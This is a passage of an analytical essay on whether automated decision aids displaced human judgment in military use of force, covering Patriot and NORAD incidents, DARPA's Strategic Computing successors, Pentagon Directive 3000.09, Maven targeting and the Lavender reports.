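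The aircraft did not respond to the battery's IFF query in Mode 4, an encrypted military code. Its IFF equipment probably had a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled all of the aircraft's IFF equipment.

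The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was cut off from the wider network. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The crew, rather than the system, launched the missile, and had about one minute to decide.

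Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused more on general types of threat than on the threats in Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This case is much better evidence for the critics than the Vincennes. A computer gave a wrong label, a qualified crew accepted it, and two people died although a human was in the loop. Automation bias in the psychological sense is less clearly the cause. The crew sent an IFF query, the check available to them, and the lack of an answer seemed to confirm the label. They also followed their training and their rules of engagement. The army had, in effect, decided beforehand that crews should accept the computer's label, because a real anti-radiation missile would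 have left them little time to do anything else.

Besides the Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a friendly US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Officers caught the errors when American computers falsely reported nuclear attacks. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live warning system. Officers took about six minutes to establish that the attack was not real. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip caused screens to show missiles that no sensor had detected. Officers again recognized the error within minutes.

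The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, investigated the failures. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blames poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to NORAD's work. GAO found that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. In 1985 testimony, GAO traced the false warnings to a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million.

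Officers could check the warnings because the faults lay between the sensors and the screens. Satellites and radars watched for missiles, and NORAD's computers combined the sensor reports and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber force. When the screens showed an attack, officers could ask the sensor sites, which had detected nothing. In June 1980 the number of missiles on the screens also kept changing, and the screens at different command posts did not match. A fault in the sensors would have been harder to expose.

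The officers' expectations helped here, whereas the crew's expectations had hurt aboard the Vincennes. The officers had no particular reason to expect a massive attack on those days, so they could more easily doubt what their screens showed.

The checks did not prevent every reaction. Fighter aircraft took off during the 1979 alarm, and bomber crews started their engines on 3 June 1980. GAO's witness said the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". But commanders could recall the fighters and order the engines shut down, so these steps gained time without committing anyone to an attack.

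### Time, evidence and the cost of waiting

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Missile warnings, 1979 and 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The crew's reports | The computer's label | The warning screens |
| Time | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About 1 minute | About 6 minutes to reject the 1979 alarm |
| Evidence for a check | Altitude on the consoles; the Sides's radar | IFF, which gave no reply; little contact with other units | Satellites and radars that officers could ask directly |
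| If nobody acted | No launch, but a real attacker might hit the ship | No launch, but a real missile might hit the battery | No retaliation, but a real attack might destroy some of the forces |
| Result | 290 people killed | 2 people killed | No weapons fired |

In both cases, a person had to act before anything could be fired. Defenders of decision aids relied on this safeguard, and it failed both times. It might still have been better than the alternatives. If the Patriot had been set to fire unless its crew intervened, with a human "on the loop", the crew would have needed a reason to stop the launch within the minute, and they had none. An automatic mode might not have spared the Airbus either, because the ship's crew had already labeled it a hostile F-14.

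More time helps only if someone uses it to get new evidence. Rogers gained more than a minute by not firing at 20 miles, but he spent most of it on the speedboats and the jammed gun, and the same people gave him more wrong reports. Ordering one officer to read the altitude from a console twice, ten seconds apart, would have taken less time and shown that the aircraft was climbing. Waiting alone would have given the Patriot crew new evidence, because the Tornado's path was about to change.

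Rogers also had less time to decide than NORAD's officers did. They could spend six minutes on the 1979 alarm because a missile from the Soviet Union took around half an hour to arrive. The airliner was covering more than six miles a minute. Another minute would have brought it from 12 miles to about six, well within the 13-mile range of a missile that Rogers thought an F-14 might carry. Rogers also believed that the ship's own defenses worked less well inside 10 miles. The time limit was partly due to the weapons on both sides, and Fogarty wrote that American naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

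That is close to the critics' argument about lost time, although neither Aegis nor Patriot used the artificial intelligence that DARPA was trying to build. The Vincennes incident gives little support to their fear that people would defer to the machine, at least aboard the ship itself. The Tornado incident supports both fears, because the people who shot the aircraft down had very little time and had learned to trust the machine.

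### What accident records leave out

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people defer to machines. Suppose computers wrongly label friendly aircraft as hostile 1,000 times, and crews catch the mistake 995 times and fire the other five times. The crews followed the machine in one case out of 200, but someone who reads only the accident reports will find that they followed it every time.

Correct or harmless decisions leave little record, as the month before the Vincennes accident shows. The Navy's 150 radio challenges appear in Fogarty's findings mostly as totals. One of the two challenges to airliners is better documented because it went badly. On 8 June the frigate Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy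 apologized. If the turn had been safe, there would probably be no detailed record of the challenge. Similarly, the 1979 and 1980 warnings are well known because nuclear forces went on alert and Congress asked why.

The bias can also run the other way. If a crew ignores a correct warning and a missile hits the ship, investigators may record the case as a failure of vigilance rather than distrust of a machine. And if a crew follows a computer's faulty advice to fire at an aircraft that happens to be hostile, the result looks like a success.

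Investigators also know in hindsight which of the many reports reaching Rogers were false. It is easy to forget that several others were true, including that the aircraft was heading toward the ship and did not answer. Crowe's defense of Rogers helps correct for this, although Crowe had an interest in defending the Navy.

People's accounts can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with what Crowe first told the public. Crowe described an aircraft outside its normal corridor, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it was inside the corridor, climbing, and flying more slowly. Four members of the Vincennes's crew had believed it was descending. If the ship had not recorded its data, their testimony might have outweighed that of the Sides's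 crew, and investigators might never have learned that the Aegis data were correct.

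## What became of the prototypes and of the rule that people decide

Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, almost unnoticed according to Roland and Shiman. By then DARPA had split its computing office in two and was mostly pursuing faster machines, because expert systems had not become the general-purpose reasoning systems it had hoped for. Some single-purpose programs worked, and a few went into military use. The Pilot's Associate has the longest documented line of successors, so it is the best place to look for evidence that authority passed from people to machines.

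### What the three applications left behind

In 1995 the Army hired McDonnell, which had built one of the two Pilot's Associates, to develop a version for attack and scout helicopters. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate cost nearly $80 million, about as much as both original contracts together. The program ended in 1999 with twelve months of flight tests in a modified Apache, according to Miller and Dorneich. Associate software had thus moved from the simulator to flight in an armed type of aircraft. The usual phrase is "human in the loop", but Bruce Tenney, who directed the program, said the aim was to "insert this computer into the loop with the crewmember".

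Nothing in Miller and Dorneich's account suggests that the helicopter version took authority away from its crew, who could narrow its permissions in flight. But they don't list which weapon functions crews let the software perform, so their account is weak evidence about the most important step, the decision to use lethal force.

The Army and Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell, carried the work into several other programs, including the Hunter Standoff Killer Team, which linked attack helicopters with a reconnaissance drone. They also carried it into the crew interface for Future Combat Systems, a family of Army vehicles that the Pentagon canceled in 2009. Miller and Dorneich also wrote in 2006 that the F-22 fighter was incorporating associate technology. Their source was a contractor, and they did not say which functions the aircraft had received.

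Engineers reused code and algorithms from the associate programs in software for oil refineries and for monitoring elderly people at home. Like the military associates, Microsoft's animated paper clip, "Clippy", guessed what its user was trying to do and offered help, but its developers had little or no contact with the military researchers.

The land vehicle left behind research on driving, and neither it nor the later vehicles described here had a weapon. Martin Marietta's engineers found that they needed more than one road-following program, because the one that assumed flat ground failed on hills and the one for hills failed on curves. In autumn, low sun reflecting off polished pebbles in the road interfered with the camera. Because the company was preparing for public demonstrations and had little time for other people's experiments, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed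 their own test vehicles in 1985. These were converted Chevrolet vans that they later called Navlab. William Whittaker, whose laboratory was to modify the vans, went on to lead the university's teams in DARPA's robot car races of 2004 to 2007.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had predicted that a scout would become an attacker, and this did happen, but in the air. The Predator drone first flew in 1994 as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, and the United States armed it with missiles in 2001. DARPA had funded one of the Predator's ancestors, though not under Strategic Computing. The critics were right that a scout's owners would be tempted to arm it, but in this case they were wrong about what would follow, because a crew on the ground still aimed and fired the missiles.

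Battle management is the hardest of the prototypes to trace. The closest modern counterpart of the carrier system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence for American commanders and helps them choose targets faster. It does much of what DARPA described in 1983, but no documented code, contracts or requirements link it to the carrier system.

| 1980s application | Later system | Evidence for a link | Who controls the use of force |
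|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | Same company, design concept and some of the same people | The crew, who set the permissions |
| Pilot's Associate | F-22 fighter | A contractor's account | The pilot |
| Land vehicle | Navlab | Same research program | Nobody; no weapon |
| Land vehicle | Armed Predator | Resemblance only | A remote crew |
| Carrier system | Maven Smart System | Resemblance only | Commanders, at least formally |

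The documented successors therefore give little support to the charge. The systems that raise it most sharply today are ones that merely resemble DARPA's.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In November 2012 Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, which set Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. The department revised it in January 2023, and that version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Like the original, the revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

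The rule requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgment, but it does not require a person to approve every attack, as many people assume. It leaves open how much judgment anyone will use in a given attack. The judgment can be a commander's, and the commander may be far away and may have acted hours earlier. "The use of force" can mean a whole operation, and the department set no minimum for "appropriate".

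A captain's order at dawn that lets the ship's computer fire by itself later in the day could well qualify as a human decision, because the captain chose the conditions and can cancel the order. McDaniel's 1988 rule about informed consent was similarly ambiguous.

The directive also defines autonomous weapons and sets conditions for them, so it does not ban them. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks are exempt. This exemption fits the automatic modes of Aegis and the close-in guns that the Navy already had.

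Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country survey on trust in algorithms, ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the revision "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

The 2012 directive includes one of the critics' main concerns. It told the armed forces to guard against *unintended engagements*, meaning force that damages people or things the operators did not mean to attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its list of possible causes included jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman saw such situations as a reason not to rely on automated decisions, but the Pentagon concluded that it should test the weapons thoroughly and have officials review them.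 The Defense Science Board, which had called computers "decision-aids, not weapons" in 1984, urged the Pentagon a few months before the directive to use autonomy "more aggressively".

The government has written stricter rules for strategic defenses and nuclear weapons, so its looser wording for other weapons was a choice. In 1988 Congress required that any firing of a strategic defense be initiated by people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

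### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the last one known to be in force. The Pentagon could have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it.

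The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives few clues about what will change. It calls for reliable, controllable AI systems that "respect the chain of command", but does not repeat the phrase about human judgment over the use of force. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and a human on the loop would satisfy that. The Pentagon could still keep the old phrase in an update and add the new requirements.

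Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes the broader step of treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, even if the missile used is an ordinary one.

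That proposal addresses the central issue in the 1980s dispute. A rule about weapons that choose their own targets barely applies to a program that gives a list of targets to an officer, who then sends a conventional aircraft. The existing approach treats such a program as an aid, no matter how rarely the officer disagrees with it. The proposal would require the Pentagon to consider how the officer and the software work together.

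Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a committee had approved its own rules, but committee approval alone does not make them law.

The Pentagon does not always follow its AI guidelines, which rank below the directive. GAO, the congressional audit agency that investigated the false missile warnings, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

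Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The survey also did not measure how often people approve attacks. But an armed force would learn that its officers had stopped checking a machine by monitoring it after delivery, and respondents for three of these projects could not say whether that monitoring would happen.

### Maven: 13,000 targets in 38 days

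Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, also quoted another official, James Mazol, as saying that the number of users had doubled since January to more than 100,000. In March the deputy defense secretary had ordered the department to make Maven a permanent program with its own budget line.

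The figures average about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. Many people worked at once, so this interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. If each target needed two hours of one analyst's attention, 86 analysts working eight-hour shifts could supply the 684 hours required each day. The Pentagon has many more analysts than that. The pace of the campaign is therefore equally compatible with careful checking and hardly any.

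Officials did not say how much time was spent on each target, what share of suggestions officers rejected, or what evidence officers had to consult before approving a suggestion. That information would settle the matter. Stanley said AI helped leaders make better decisions, faster, which is close to what Robert Cooper promised Congress in 1984. A count of targets struck is evidence only that decisions were faster.

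Witnesses at a hearing in Washington that same month raised the other possibility, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already drawn attention to the Pentagon's targeting software in the spring. However, the result of a strike does not show how it came about. In the Vincennes case, the recordings showed that the crew had misread correct information from the machine, which the wreckage could not have shown. To establish that an officer deferred to Maven, investigators would need a similar record of what the software displayed and what the officer opened, read and approved.

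Maven's growth makes one of the older worries more pressing, because it may leave officers with fewer independent ways to check when something seems wrong. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the armed forces had used to analyze data. Using a single system saves work and spares officers from copying data between screens. NORAD's officers, however, rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 by asking the radar and satellite sites directly. Errors have become harder to notice if the systems Maven replaced drew on separate sources or used separate methods, but little is lost if they only displayed the same data in different ways.

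*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. According to the headline, civilian harm increased when the technology arrived. The timing alone doesn't show that the technology was the cause, since more strikes or looser rules could have had the same effect, and President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. The finding counts against claims that targeting software by itself makes war more precise, but it doesn't show that people handed their judgment to the software.

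### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The only widely reported figure for time per target comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with experience of the war, said that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham reported that the army had checked a sample and knew that about one label in ten was wrong.

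The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own orders.

Both accounts of the checks could be accurate, since the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they remembered doing. The rules may have asked for an independent examination while the staff, under pressure to produce targets, treated a glance as sufficient. But the military also denied the officers' account of what the software was for, and on that point one side must be wrong. The officers were anonymous, and the military has an obvious interest in having its version believed.

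If the 20-second figure is right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an error rate of one in ten, about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong, and confirming that the target was a man would have caught very few of them.

On Abraham's account, that time limit came from the number of targets commanders wanted and the number of people they assigned to check them. The Patriot crew had about a minute because they believed a weapon was flying at them. A suspect at home may leave, but an analyst can usually spend five minutes on the file first. Five minutes each for 37,000 names comes to more than 3,000 hours, which a large intelligence service could find if it wanted to.

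DARPA and its critics both expected fast attacks to leave too little time for human judgment, but they paid little attention to the volume of machine suggestions. A machine that produces suggestions faster than a staff can examine them also creates time pressure, even in a slow war against an enemy with no air force. This effect is the best modern support for the claim that decision aids can lead to automated lethal decisions in practice, although the evidence for it is disputed testimony about a system with no known connection to DARPA.

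### When suppliers set limits

In the 1980s, contractors built what the Pentagon specified, but the companies that now sell it AI models have their own rules. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly quarreled over such rules. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused to allow use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

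The two sides' stated positions on weapons were fairly close. Amodei objected, as Frederick Brooks had in 1984, that the machines were not good enough yet. "Human involvement" in the Pentagon's reply can be read as broadly as "appropriate levels" in the directive, since a captain who switches on an automatic mode is involved. The two sides could not agree on whether the government alone, acting within the law, should have the final say about use, or whether the supplier should share it.

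Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is slightly narrower, because a company can state a restriction in advance without having the power to shut anything off. Still, a supplier that wants to keep its contracts has good reason to adopt the lawyers' interpretation.

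The memorandum removes one possible check without saying that machines should make lethal decisions. Commanders remain responsible, and the directive still applies. But pilots were an effective check on the Pilot's Associate because they could refuse to use it, and the memorandum gives a supplier that distrusts its own product less room to refuse.

### Other reasons to automate

DARPA's Strategic Computing program could not have started the move toward weapons that fire automatically. The Navy commissioned its first Aegis cruiser in January 1983, nine months before DARPA published its plan, and close-in guns that fire by themselves had entered service before that. To show that the program contributed, one would need a case in which an armed force gave a machine more authority over the use of force because an earlier decision aid had worked well. There is no clear case of this among the documented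 successors of the Pilot's Associate, though there may be one in secret programs that outsiders cannot examine.

Cheap drones are a more direct cause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 because, he said, inexpensive, mass-produced drones can defeat costly older weapons. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo describes the command's mission as building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on a weapon than the enemy loses to it.

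"Unmanned" in the name does not mean autonomous, since the word covers a drone that a soldier steers through a video link as well as one that finds and attacks targets on its own. But using many drones does give an army a reason to automate. If every drone needs its own pilot, flying 10,000 at once takes 10,000 pilots. An army can avoid this by having one person supervise many drones, but that person can then give less attention to each, as with the Army's planned platoons of robot vehicles.

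Jamming also makes autonomy attractive, because a remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link, unless software on board can finish the attack. How much of the decision passes to the software depends on when the link fails. If the pilot has already picked out a tank, a person has chosen the target and the software only has to keep following it. If the link fails earlier, the drone must find a target by itself or give up. Jamming does not make autonomy necessary, however, because a pilot can keep control through a thin optical fiber trailed by the drone, which radio jamming cannot affect. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones of this kind.

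Machine learning then made target recognition feasible. Nobody could write rules for an expert system to recognize a truck in any light and from any angle, but a neural network learns to do this from many labeled pictures. Of the causes considered here, this best explains why target recognition spread in the 2010s and not in the 1990s.

The change also removed the openness that DARPA had valued in expert systems. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, not in rules that an officer could read and have someone correct.

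Military experience has not made people reliable judges either. Ramos (2026) draws on service with an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for keeping human judgment in decisions to kill, though the title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, shows how badly that judgment can fail.
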